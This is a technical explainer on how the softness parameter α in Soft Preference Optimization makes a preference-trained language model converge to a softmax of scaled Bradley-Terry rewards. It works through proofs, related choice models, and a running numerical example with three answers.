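# The softness parameter in preference optimisation: how Bradley-Terry comparisons lead a policy to a softmax of scaled rewards

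## What are the Bradley-Terry model, the softmax and a preference-trained policy?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or sometimes another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. Developers use it on a model that has already learned to predict text, partly because comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one.

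The comparisons do not determine how strongly the model should favour the preferred answer. Suppose two readers out of three prefer answer A to answer B. The model could learn to give A every time, or to give A twice as often as B, matching the readers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to be wary of copying people's frequencies, because a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception half the time. However, a model that always gives the preferred answer has no variety, and it treats a narrow preference the same as a unanimous one.

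The softness parameter, α, is a number that sets the policy a model ends up with when trained by SPO, a method from *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024), which Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Schuurmans (2026) later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They prove, as their central theorem, that if comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from statistics, an ideal learner with unlimited data ends at a softmax of hidden scores divided by α.

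### Policies and preference data

A policy, in the reinforcement learning sense, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. For a language model, π(y|x) is the probability that the model responds to prompt x with y, where y is a whole answer. The model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

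Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, a winning answer and a losing answer. In the usual procedure, which Rafailov and colleagues describe, the model generates both answers before preference training, and human labellers choose between them. An entry records which answer won but not by how much, and a different labeller might have chosen the other one. We therefore model the probability that a labeller who sees answers y1 and y2 prefers y1.

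### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x,y), its reward, and that

P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = σ(r1 − r2),

where r1 and r2 are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a coin toss. The formula is much older than language models: Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. Statisticians have since fitted it to wine tastings, journal citations and animal behaviour.

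Dividing the chance that y1 wins by the chance that it loses cancels the denominators and gives odds of exp(r1 − r2). The difference in reward, r1 − r2, is therefore the log-odds that y1 wins. A difference of 0.69 means odds of about 2 to 1, and a difference of 2.3 means about 10 to 1.

If a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and their values of exp(r) are 6, 3 and 1, then their rewards r are about 1.79, 1.10 and 0.

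| Comparison | Odds | Reward gap | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 2/3 |
| B against C | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 3/4 |
| A against C | 6 to 1 | 1.79 | 6/7 |

The odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A beats C at 6 to 1. Once labellers have compared A with B and B with C often enough, the model therefore determines the odds between A and C. It also rules out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. This restriction is enough to produce the formula. Hamilton and colleagues retell an argument for this that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1955. If odds multiply along every chain, then log-odds add, and they can add consistently only if each is a difference between two scores.

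Only differences between rewards matter, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Adding 5 to each of the three rewards changes the values of exp(r) to roughly 890, 445 and 148, which are still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The constant may even vary from prompt to prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rewards on different prompts are therefore not comparable, and an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities. For example, doubling them turns the odds of A over B from 2 to 1 into 4 to 1.

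### From pairs to a softmax

The softmax turns a list of scores into a probability distribution. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(y) = exp(r(x,y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(x,y′)) over every possible output y′.

In the example the sum is 10, so the softmax gives A 60 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. It is called "soft" because the highest score gets the largest share but the others still get some share, whereas a hard maximum would give everything to A.

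A policy that answers the prompt with these probabilities gives A 60 per cent of the time and either A or B 90 per cent of the time. Among the answers that are A or B, two thirds are therefore A, which is exactly how often labellers prefer A to B. The same holds for any pair, because Z appears in every term and cancels, leaving exp(r1)/(exp(r1) + exp(r2)), the Bradley-Terry formula. *Soft Preference Optimization* defines a policy's own preference for y1 over y2 as this conditional probability, the probability that the policy outputs y1 given that it outputs y1 or y2.

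The odds between responses also determine the policy. If the odds are 2 to 1 between A and B and 3 to 1 between B and C, and the probabilities add up to one, the policy must be 60/30/10. This is the α = 1 case of the SPO theorem.

The 60 per cent is A's softmax share, which is different from its win rate. If each answer is compared with the other two equally often, A wins about 76 per cent of its comparisons, B 54 per cent and C 20 per cent. These win rates depend on which answers are compared, while the softmax shares depend on the rewards of all the possible outputs.

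### Luce's axiom and random utility

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule from his choice axiom, which requires that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If people choose A over B at 2 to 1 when those are the only two options, they should still do so when C is added. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent two-stage form, in which the chance of choosing A from the full set equals the chance of choosing either A or B from that set, times the chance of choosing A when only A and B are available. If people choose A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, this gives 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for A. Luce proved that, provided neither option in a pair ever has zero probability, the axiom holds exactly when choices follow a softmax of some set of scores. Economists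 call the rule multinomial logit, a name that *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) uses interchangeably with Luce's. The axiom describes people less well when one option duplicates another. In the example, adding an exact copy of A raises the combined share of the two copies from 60 to 75 per cent (12/16), although nobody has been offered anything new. Luce expected the axiom to suit simple decisions better than complex ones that people make in stages.

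In the random-utility reading, the same probabilities come from noise in the labeller's judgement. Each time a labeller looks at an answer, its apparent value is the reward plus a random error, and the labeller picks the answer that looks better. L. L. Thurstone proposed this in 1927 with normally distributed errors. The model becomes Bradley-Terry if the errors instead follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of an error below t is exp(−exp(−t)). The difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, so the chance that r1 plus its error exceeds r2 plus its error is σ(r1 − r2).

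A change of variable in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) makes the calculation short for more than two options. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, such as the time a radioactive atom takes to decay. The answer with the highest reward plus error is therefore the one with the shortest wait, where each answer's wait ends at a rate of exp(r) and r is its reward. If answers A, B and C have rates 6, 3 and 1, the combined rate is 10, and A comes first six times in ten. Each answer's probability of coming first is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the answers, which is the softmax.

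Hamilton and colleagues report one rationale from 1967 for assuming Gumbel errors. If a sensation is the largest of many small independent stimuli, its distribution tends under common conditions to a Gumbel, while if it is their average, the distribution tends to a normal. It isn't obvious that either account describes someone comparing two chatbot answers. The choice of distribution hardly matters for pairs, since models with normal and Gumbel errors usually fit almost identically. It does matter when there are more than two options, because normal errors then yield no softmax and violate Luce's axiom, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out.

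Yellott also proved that pairs alone cannot identify the noise. Certain other error distributions give the Bradley-Terry probability on every pair, but only Gumbel errors satisfy Luce's axiom once people choose among three options. So labellers could fit the table above perfectly and still choose in some proportion other than 60/30/10 when shown all three answers at once. Ordinary preference datasets contain only pairs and cannot rule this out. The argument about policies holds either way, because a policy has one fixed list of probabilities for a prompt, and restricting such a list to a subset always satisfies Luce's axiom. A policy that agrees with the labellers on every pair must therefore be the softmax, however the labellers would choose among three answers.

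The size of the noise also affects what a "reward" means. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise vary from prompt to prompt and shows that comparisons reveal only the reward gap divided by the noise scale. If the labellers' errors on the example prompt were twice as large and the underlying values stayed the same, the odds of A over B would fall from 2 to about 1.4, and the Bradley-Terry rewards would be half as far apart. A small gap in these rewards can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that the labellers were unsure how to judge them.

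Papers also differ on what the noise represents. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats it as private tastes that vary from person to person around a shared value. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate set of values and adds noise to those. A two-thirds majority for A can therefore come from a population in which everyone wavers, or from one in which two thirds firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. A single comparison from each labeller does not distinguish these two cases.

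### Entropy, KL divergence and the reference model

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a policy on a given prompt, it is −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), summed over all outputs. It is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when every output is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the 60/30/10 policy has an entropy of about 0.90, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split. The exponential of 0.90 is roughly 2.5, which means the policy is as spread out as an even choice among roughly 2.5 answers.

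Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. In preference training the other distribution is usually the reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it was before the preference training began. The divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The divergence is zero only when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows quickly when the policy often gives an output that the reference model almost never gives. If the reference model gave A, B and C a third each, the 60/30/10 policy would have a divergence of 0.20, which is the even split's entropy of 1.10 minus the policy's 0.90. With an even reference, lowering the divergence is therefore the same as raising the policy's entropy. This equivalence fails for real reference models, which are very far from even. The order of the two distributions also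 matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.24.

Many training methods penalise this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Training with and without a reward model

That learned reward comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After some supervised training on good examples, developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting it so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to its numbers, makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus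 a KL penalty, which is weighted by the KL coefficient, β. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO instead trains the policy directly on the preference data, much as in ordinary supervised learning. SPO does too. One attraction of this approach is that errors in a separate reward model can't affect the policy.

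Researchers call such methods "reward-free" or "reward-model-free". The shorter label can mislead, because rewards still appear in the theory even though nobody trains a separate reward model. DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model and rewrites the hidden reward in terms of the policy and the reference model. The trained policy therefore carries an implicit reward, which is why the subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". SPO relies on rewards even less, since its loss compares the policy's preferences with the labellers' choices and would make sense even if no hidden scores existed. Rewards enter SPO only in the analysis of where training ends up.

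## Why does the pairwise loss lead to a softmax of scaled rewards?

SPO adjusts a policy until its own preferences, meaning its relative chances of giving each of two answers, agree with the labellers' choices. The simplest loss would be minus the logarithm of the preference for the winning answer, averaged over the dataset. *Soft Preference Optimization* first raises the policy's probabilities to the power α:

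L(π) = −(1/α) E log [π(w)^α / (π(w)^α + π(l)^α)].

Here w is the winner, l is the loser, E is the average over comparisons, and α is positive. The notation omits the prompt x because the argument is the same for every prompt. Setting α = 1 recovers the simplest loss. In practice SPO adds a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model, but its theorems cover only the preference loss.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π(w)^α turns it into σ(α log[π(w)/π(l)]). This is logistic regression, with α times the policy's log-odds as the prediction of the labellers' log-odds. Suppose the policy gives A twice as often as B. The predicted odds that labellers prefer A are then 2 to 1 if α = 1 and 4 to 1 if α = 2. With α = 2, the policy needs to favour A by only about 1.41 to 1 for the predicted odds to be 2 to 1, so a larger α leads to a flatter policy.

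Training moves the policy along the negative gradient, which is

−∇L = E [ π(l)^α / (π(w)^α + π(l)^α) × (∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)) ].

Each comparison raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The fraction in front is the probability that the policy gave to the wrong outcome. It is 0.1 if the policy predicted the winner with 90 per cent confidence, and 0.9 if it predicted the loser with 90 per cent confidence. The 1/α at the front of the loss only cancels the factor of α produced by differentiating the logarithm, and does not change where the minimum lies.

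### Where the loss is smallest

Consider a single pair, y1 and y2. Let p be the probability that a labeller prefers y1, and let q = σ(α log(π1/π2)) be the policy's prediction of p, where π1 and π2 are the policy's probabilities for the two answers. The average loss on this pair is

−(1/α) [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Answer y1 wins a share p of the comparisons, and each win pushes the policy towards y1 with strength 1 − q. It loses the other 1 − p, and each loss pushes the policy away with strength q. The net push is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q. The policy therefore moves towards y1 while q is below p, moves away while q is above p, and stops moving when they are equal.

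Under the Bradley-Terry model p = σ(r1 − r2). The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so q = p requires

α log(π1/π2) = r1 − r2, or equivalently π1/π2 = exp((r1 − r2)/α).

The softmax π(y) = exp(r(y)/α)/Z has these odds on every pair, because the normalising constant Z cancels. It therefore minimises the loss on every pair, and so also the average loss, whatever the mix of pairs in the dataset. No other policy can do this, because the odds between answers determine the whole distribution.

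In the running example, the values of exp(r) for A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1. With α = 2, the policy's probabilities are proportional to the square roots of these values, 2.45, 1.73 and 1, so they are about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. The policy's odds of A over B are therefore 1.41 to 1, and the loss squares them, which gives the labellers' odds of 2 to 1.

The Bradley-Terry assumption allows a single policy to fit every pair. Three answers make three pairs, but a policy over three answers has only two independent odds. Suppose labellers preferred A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, but A to C at only 2 to 1. No policy could match all three, and the policy that minimised the loss would be a compromise that depended on how often each pair appeared. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C must be the product of the other two, or 6 to 1. One policy can then match all three pairs, and it minimises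 the loss however often each pair appears.

The minimum loss is above zero because labellers disagree. With α = 1, the lowest possible loss on A against B is 0.64, the entropy of a 2/3 to 1/3 split.

### Why there is only one minimum

For an idealised policy, the loss is convex, so gradient training can't get stuck away from the lowest point. Such a policy is a softmax of free numbers called logits, one per answer, so log(π1/π2) is the difference between two logits. The second derivative of a pair's loss with respect to this difference is α q(1 − q), which is always positive. Each pair's loss is therefore convex in the logits, and so is the sum over all pairs.

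A sum of bowls can still have a flat direction. If each logit z(y) changes at a rate v(y), the curvature of the total loss is

α Σ m q(1 − q) (v1 − v2)²,

where the sum runs over pairs and m is the share of comparisons that a pair receives. This is zero only when v1 = v2 for every pair that labellers compare. If they compare every pair, all the logits must be changing at the same rate, which leaves the policy as it was. The loss therefore has one minimising policy and no other resting point.

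The same formula shows that the result needs only a chain of comparisons connecting any two answers. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough, without comparing A with C. If nobody compares C with anything, the loss at α = 1 fixes the ratio of A to B at 2 to 1 but leaves C's share open, so a 60/30/10 policy and a 2/1/97 policy have the same loss. DPO has a related problem. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that its loss can have several minimisers, only one of which gives an implicit reward that lines up with the true one.

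### Theorem 1 and its proof

The 2024 preprint of *Soft Preference Optimization* states the result as Theorem 1. It assumes a finite set of prompts and answers, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The data distribution must have full support, so every prompt has some chance of appearing with every ordered pair of answers. The policy must be tabular, so that training can set each answer's probability separately. The loss is averaged over the data distribution rather than a sample, which amounts to having unlimited data. Under these conditions, the softmax of r/α is the unique minimiser of the preference loss, the loss has no other stationary point, and gradient flow leads to the softmax from any policy that gives every answer some probability. The theorem covers every α ≥ 0, although α = 0 needs separate treatment.

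The tabular assumption removes the local minima and saddle points that a neural network could introduce. In a network, the same weights produce the probabilities of all the answers, so a step that raises the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of many others. The loss is convex in the logits of whole answers, but it need not be convex in the weights. A finite dataset also breaks the last condition, since a pair compared only once has a recorded win rate of 0 or 1.

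The preprint's proof does not go through convexity. It takes the probabilities themselves as the parameters, where the loss need not be convex, and shows that training always brings the policy closer to the target in ordinary Euclidean distance. Write t(y) for the target, the softmax of r/α. Raising t to the power α gives back numbers proportional to exp(r), so the labellers' probability for a pair is t1^α/(t1^α + t2^α), and the policy's prediction is the same expression with π in place of t. Subtracting one from the other gives

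p − q = c × [(t1 π2)^α − (t2 π1)^α],

where c is positive. This net push acts on the logarithms of the probabilities, so it changes π1 at a rate of (p − q)/π1 and π2 at a rate of −(p − q)/π2. Multiplying each rate by that answer's current distance from its target and adding the two gives the pair's effect on the squared distance Σ(π − t)². After some cancellation, the effect is

−c′ × (a^α − b^α)(a − b), with a = t1 π2 and b = t2 π1,

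where c′ is also positive. Raising two positive numbers to the same positive power never changes which of them is larger. The two brackets therefore have the same sign, their product is never negative, and the pair never pushes the policy away from the target. The effect is zero only if a = b, which is to say that the policy already has the target odds on that pair. If every pair has the target odds, the policy has arrived.

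The gradient can point towards values that do not add up to one, so the proof projects it back onto the set of valid distributions. This does not invalidate the argument, because the current policy and the target are both valid distributions.

Although the total distance always shrinks, a single answer's probability can temporarily move away from its target. If the example starts from an even three-way split, with α = 1 and each pair appearing equally often, B starts at 33 per cent, slightly above its target of 30. The policy initially predicts even odds for every pair. B's win rate against C is further above even than its win rate against A is below, so B's probability rises at first. It falls later, when A has pulled ahead.

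The preprint defines its target distribution only for α up to 1, but the proof works for every positive α. The proof describes a continuous flow, but real optimisers take finite steps that can overshoot.

### Weighted pairs, best-of-n choices and rankings

Some comparisons are more useful than others, so SPO also has a version that multiplies each comparison by a weight μ. The weight must be positive and symmetric, meaning that it stays the same if the winning and losing answers are swapped. It may depend on the current policy. One suggested μ is proportional to (π(w) + π(l))^γ with γ > 0, which gives less weight to pairs of answers that the policy rarely produces.

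The weight doesn't move the end point because it multiplies a pair's wins and losses equally. The net push becomes μ(p − q), which is still zero exactly when q = p. A weight that depended on the winner would move the end point. If only A's wins over B counted double, the policy's prediction for that pair would settle at odds of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

*Soft Preference Optimization* states this for any symmetric positive weight μ in Theorem 2. The training procedure must treat μ as a constant at each step and not differentiate through it. Otherwise the policy could lower its loss by shrinking the weight on pairs where labellers disagree, since such pairs have a positive loss even at the best possible prediction. Because μ still changes between steps, training no longer follows the gradient of any fixed function, and the convexity argument doesn't apply directly. The distance argument still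 applies, because the weights only multiply each pair's effect by a positive number. Theorem 2 is therefore stated in terms of the fixed point of a flow, rather than a minimum as in Theorem 1.

Some datasets show a labeller n answers and record only the best. SPO's loss for these is

−(1/α) E log [π(best)^α / Σ π(y_i)^α],

where the sum runs over the n answers shown, and symmetric weights are again optional. Theorem 3 gives the same end point, the softmax of r/α, for every positive α. It needs labellers to choose each answer in proportion to exp(r) among those shown, which is Luce's rule and a stronger condition than Bradley-Terry on pairs. If labellers fitted Bradley-Terry on pairs but chose differently among three answers, as Yellott showed is possible, pairwise training and best-of-n training would lead to different policies.

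The proof again tracks the distance to the target. The preprint uses a lemma proved with a Lagrangian and two separate cases, but a covariance argument is shorter. For each answer shown, let s be the labellers' chance of choosing it, q the policy's predicted chance, and ρ = s/q. The effect on the squared distance is then a negative multiple of the covariance between ρ^(1/α) and ρ, taken with the probabilities q. This covariance cannot be negative because ρ^(1/α) increases with ρ, so the distance never grows. The covariance is zero only when ρ is the same for all the answers, and then the prediction is exact.

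Theorem 4 covers full rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, in which a labeller picks the best answer by Luce's rule, then the best of those that remain, and so on. In the example, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. SPO's ranking loss is a sum of best-of-n losses over shrinking sets, so this ranking contributes one term for choosing A from all three and another for choosing B over C. Every term moves the policy towards the same softmax, so their sum does too.

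### The case α = 0

Dividing by α makes no sense when α is zero, so *Soft Preference Optimization* defines a separate loss for that case:

L(π) = −(1/2) E log [π(w)/π(l)].

An expansion shows where it comes from. With d for the log-odds of the winner over the loser, the ordinary loss on one comparison is

(log 2)/α − d/2 + α d²/8 − ...

for small values of αd. The first term is a constant that training ignores. As α shrinks, the second term stays and the third disappears. But the third term is what bends the loss into a bowl. Without it every comparison pushes with a fixed strength of one half, however lopsided the policy has already become.

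Theorem 1 gives the highest-reward answer as the unique minimiser at α = 0. This is wrong as stated, because the loss has no minimum. Define the net wins n(y) of an answer as the share of all comparisons that it wins minus the share that it loses. Collecting terms turns the loss into

L(π) = −(1/2) Σ n(y) log π(y).

Net wins sum to zero across all the answers, so unless every answer has zero net wins, at least one has a negative total. Driving that answer's probability towards zero sends the loss to minus infinity. The proof also fails at α = 0, because it recovers the labellers' proportions by raising the target to the power α, and any positive number raised to the power zero is 1.

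The policy that training produces therefore depends on which pairs the dataset contains. With free logits, each logit grows at a constant rate proportional to its answer's net wins, and the answer with the most net wins eventually gets all the probability. The table shows this for two datasets in which labellers have the same preferences, so A beats B 2 to 1 in both.

| Share of comparisons (AB / BC / AC) | Net wins of A | Net wins of B | Net wins of C | Answer that takes over |
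|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.349 | 0.056 | −0.405 | A |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.105 | 0.367 | −0.471 | B |

In the second dataset, B wins mostly against C, a weak opponent, and ends with all the probability even though labellers prefer A. If every pair is equally common, net wins rank the answers in the same order as their rewards, so the best answer gets all the probability. The result also depends on how the policy is parameterised. If training changes the probabilities directly, as in the preprint's proof, C reaches zero first in the second dataset. A and B then settle at shares proportional to their net wins, about 22 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B.

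For any positive α, the minimiser is still the softmax of r/α. As α shrinks towards zero, this softmax puts nearly all the probability on A, regardless of which pairs are common. At α = 0.1, the odds of A over B at the minimum are already 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1.

The two cases are harder to tell apart during training, because a policy with a small α behaves almost as if α were zero until the differences between its log-probabilities are comparable to 1/α. On the second dataset, a policy with free logits and α = 0.01 that starts from equal probabilities first comes to favour B over A at odds of more than a million to one, and switches to A only much later. One experiment in the SPO preprint used α values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.001, matching a preference of 2 to 1 requires a difference of 693 in log-probability between the two answers. If training stops well short of this difference,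 or a KL penalty keeps the policy from reaching it, the policy could reflect net wins more than rewards.

### The same softmax in reinforcement learning

The softmax of r/α is also the solution to a problem that involves no comparisons at all. Suppose that we know the rewards and want a policy with a high average reward that also stays varied. We can maximise the average reward plus α times the entropy. For any policy π,

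average reward + α × entropy = α log Z − α KL(π‖t),

where t is the softmax of r/α and Z is its normalising constant. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = t. The preference loss and the entropy bonus therefore lead to the same place, with the same α. *ADPO* (2025), which develops a variant of DPO, reads the relation in the other direction: r = α log t + α log Z. The policy's log-probabilities therefore reveal the rewards up to a constant.

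*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) extends this connection to tasks that take many steps, such as controlling a robot. At each step, an agent sees a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value of an action, Q(s,a), includes the later rewards it makes possible. The "soft-optimal" value Q* also includes a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy at each step. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trains a policy to maximise the total of these rewards and bonuses.

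Their theorem assumes that an annotator compares two actions in the same state and prefers a to b with probability σ(κ[Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)]). The number κ measures how reliably the annotator favours the better action. (The paper calls it β, which usually stands for the KL coefficient in preference training.) The loss is SPO's without the factor 1/α, so its minimum is in the same place but its gradient shrinks in proportion to α. For a tabular policy, the unique minimiser is

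π(a|s) = exp(κQ*(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(κQ*(s,a′)/α), summed over actions a′.

This is also the best policy for soft actor-critic when λ = α/κ. A related theorem in the appendix covers comparisons between whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions).

The proof uses convexity, much as above, but one step does not hold. At a stationary point, the policy's predicted wins for each action, summed over all opponents, must equal the annotator's. The paper subtracts one of these equations from another and concludes that every pair must match. This step drops two sums that need not cancel, and when they are included the equation reduces to 0 = 0. The theorem is still true because the softmax satisfies all the equations, and convexity allows only one policy to do so. The theorem also assumes that every pair of actions is equally common, and Khorasani and colleagues suggest reweighting real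 data to approximate this. SPO's first two theorems show that this reweighting is unnecessary, since uneven frequencies do not change the end point if they are symmetric.

A more serious limitation is that Q* depends on λ. The annotator's preferences must already reflect the entropy bonus that the agent will receive in later states, and λ must equal α/κ. If α changes while the annotator's judgements stay the same, the policy is still a softmax of κQ*/α, but it is no longer the best policy for the entropy-regularised task. This problem doesn't arise when the task has only one step, as when we treat a language model's whole answer as a single action. There are then no later states, so differences in Q* are differences in reward, and with κ = 1 the theorem reduces to SPO's.

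The paper reports that results on six simulated control tasks confirm the theorem. In those runs, the algorithm generated its own comparisons and always labelled the action with the higher estimated value as the winner. These labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, which would let the worse action win some of the time. If the estimated values stayed fixed, minimising the loss would increase the odds of the winning action over the other without limit, and the policy would not settle at the softmax in the theorem.

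## What changes in the policy when the softness parameter changes?

In the ideal case, where training reaches the softmax of r/α, changing α changes how lopsided the policy is but not which answers it favours. The policy's odds between any two answers are

π(y1)/π(y2) = exp((r1 − r2)/α) = [exp(r1 − r2)]^(1/α).

The quantity in square brackets is the labellers' odds, so the policy's odds are the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/α. With α = 0.5 the policy squares them, and with α = 2 it takes their square root. It reproduces them exactly only at α = 1, a case known as preference matching. For the three answers in the running example, whose values of exp(r) are 6, 3 and 1, this gives:

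| α | A | B | C | Odds of A over B | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.41 to 1 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 to 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 4 to 1 | 1.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 1.79 | 0.01 |

The policy approaches an even split across the answers as α grows without limit, and the probability of A approaches 1 as α shrinks towards zero. If two answers tied for the highest reward, they would share the probability equally however small α became, because the ratio of their probabilities would be 1 raised to a power, which is always 1.

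The answers rank the same in every row, because raising two positive numbers to the same positive power doesn't change which is larger. If labellers prefer a worse answer, no choice of α will rank the better one first.

An individual answer's share can still rise and then fall as α shrinks. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to 1/α is its reward minus the policy's average reward, so an answer gains share as α falls only while its reward is above that average. B's reward of 1.10 is above the average of 0.96 under an even split, so B gains share at first as α falls from a very large value. Its share peaks at about 34 per cent near α = 3.9, where the policy's average reward reaches 1.10, and then declines.

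The ranking of groups of answers can also change. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, point out that a language model can give the correct answer more probability than any single incorrect one and still usually be wrong, because the incorrect answers together have more. Suppose that at α = 1 the correct answer has 40 per cent and six incorrect answers have 10 per cent each. Halving α squares the odds between any two answers, so the correct answer outweighs the six incorrect ones combined by 16 to 6 and appears 73 per cent of the time.

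### Small values of α and weak preferences

When α is small, the policy favours the preferred answer much more strongly than the labellers do. If 80 per cent of labellers prefer one of two answers, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. At α = 0.1 the policy's odds are 4^10, or 1,048,576 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this example to explain why RLHF and DPO reduce variety. It puts the usual KL coefficients for those methods between 0.01 and 0.1. The coefficient has the same effect as α here if the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

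They also argue that such a policy would settle on one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people had no strong preference between them. That depends on how weak the preference is and on the value of the coefficient. If labellers split 51 to 49, the policy splits about 60 to 40 with a coefficient of 0.1, but with a coefficient of 0.01 it gives the slightly preferred word 98 per cent of the time.

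α can be thought of as a distance between rewards. If one answer's reward is lower than another's by α, the policy gives it about 37 per cent as much probability, and if it is lower by 3α, about 5 per cent as much. At α = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 therefore makes the weaker answer rare, although labellers comparing the two directly would prefer the stronger one only 57 per cent of the time.

### The price of certainty

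As α decreases, the policy's average reward rises and its entropy falls (last two columns of the table). α is the rate at which the policy trades average reward for entropy.

The softmax of r/α is the policy that maximises the average reward plus α times the entropy, and we can see how the two balance by moving a tiny amount of probability from y2 to y1. Per unit of probability moved, the average reward rises by r1 − r2 and the entropy falls by log(π1/π2). At the best policy no such move can help, so the gain must equal the cost:

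r1 − r2 = α log(π1/π2).

In the 60/30/10 softmax policy, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A would raise the average reward by about 0.007 and lower the entropy by about 0.007. These changes cancel at α = 1, but at α = 0.5 the loss of entropy would count only half as much, so the move would improve the objective.

Every answer has a positive probability at the optimum, because entropy rises infinitely fast as an answer's probability increases from zero. Physicists call the combined objective a free energy, as Gao and Pavel (2017) note in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*.

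We can therefore read α as the average reward gained per nat of entropy given up, where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the inverse, 1/α, as an exchange rate between information and utility. A proof in *Let it Calm* (2025) gives the rate exactly. It concerns the temperature of a language model's next-token softmax but applies equally to whole answers. As 1/α increases, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards under the policy, and the entropy falls at 1/α times that variance. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that a small decrease in entropy raises the average reward by α times that decrease.

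The table is consistent with this. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.5 lowers the entropy by 0.30 nats and raises the average reward by 0.21. That is 0.70 units of reward per nat, which lies between the two values of α. Between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1 the rate falls to 0.30 units per nat, so each further nat of entropy removed adds less reward than the one before.

The softness parameter α also limits how much average reward a soft policy can lose. A policy that always gave the best answer would have zero entropy, so its combined score would equal the highest reward. The softmax has at least as high a combined score, so its average reward falls short of the highest reward by at most α times its entropy. With n possible answers, the entropy is at most log n, so the bound becomes looser as n grows. For three answers at α = 0.1, the bound is 0.11, and the true shortfall is less than 0.001.

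We can also set the trade-off by fixing a target for reward or entropy instead of choosing α directly. Among all policies with an average reward of 1.40 in the example, the 60/30/10 policy has the highest entropy, since any policy with the same reward and more entropy would have scored higher on the combined objective. If we instead maximised average reward subject to a minimum entropy, α would be the multiplier on that constraint, which economists call a shadow price. It is the rate at which average reward would rise as we lowered the minimum.

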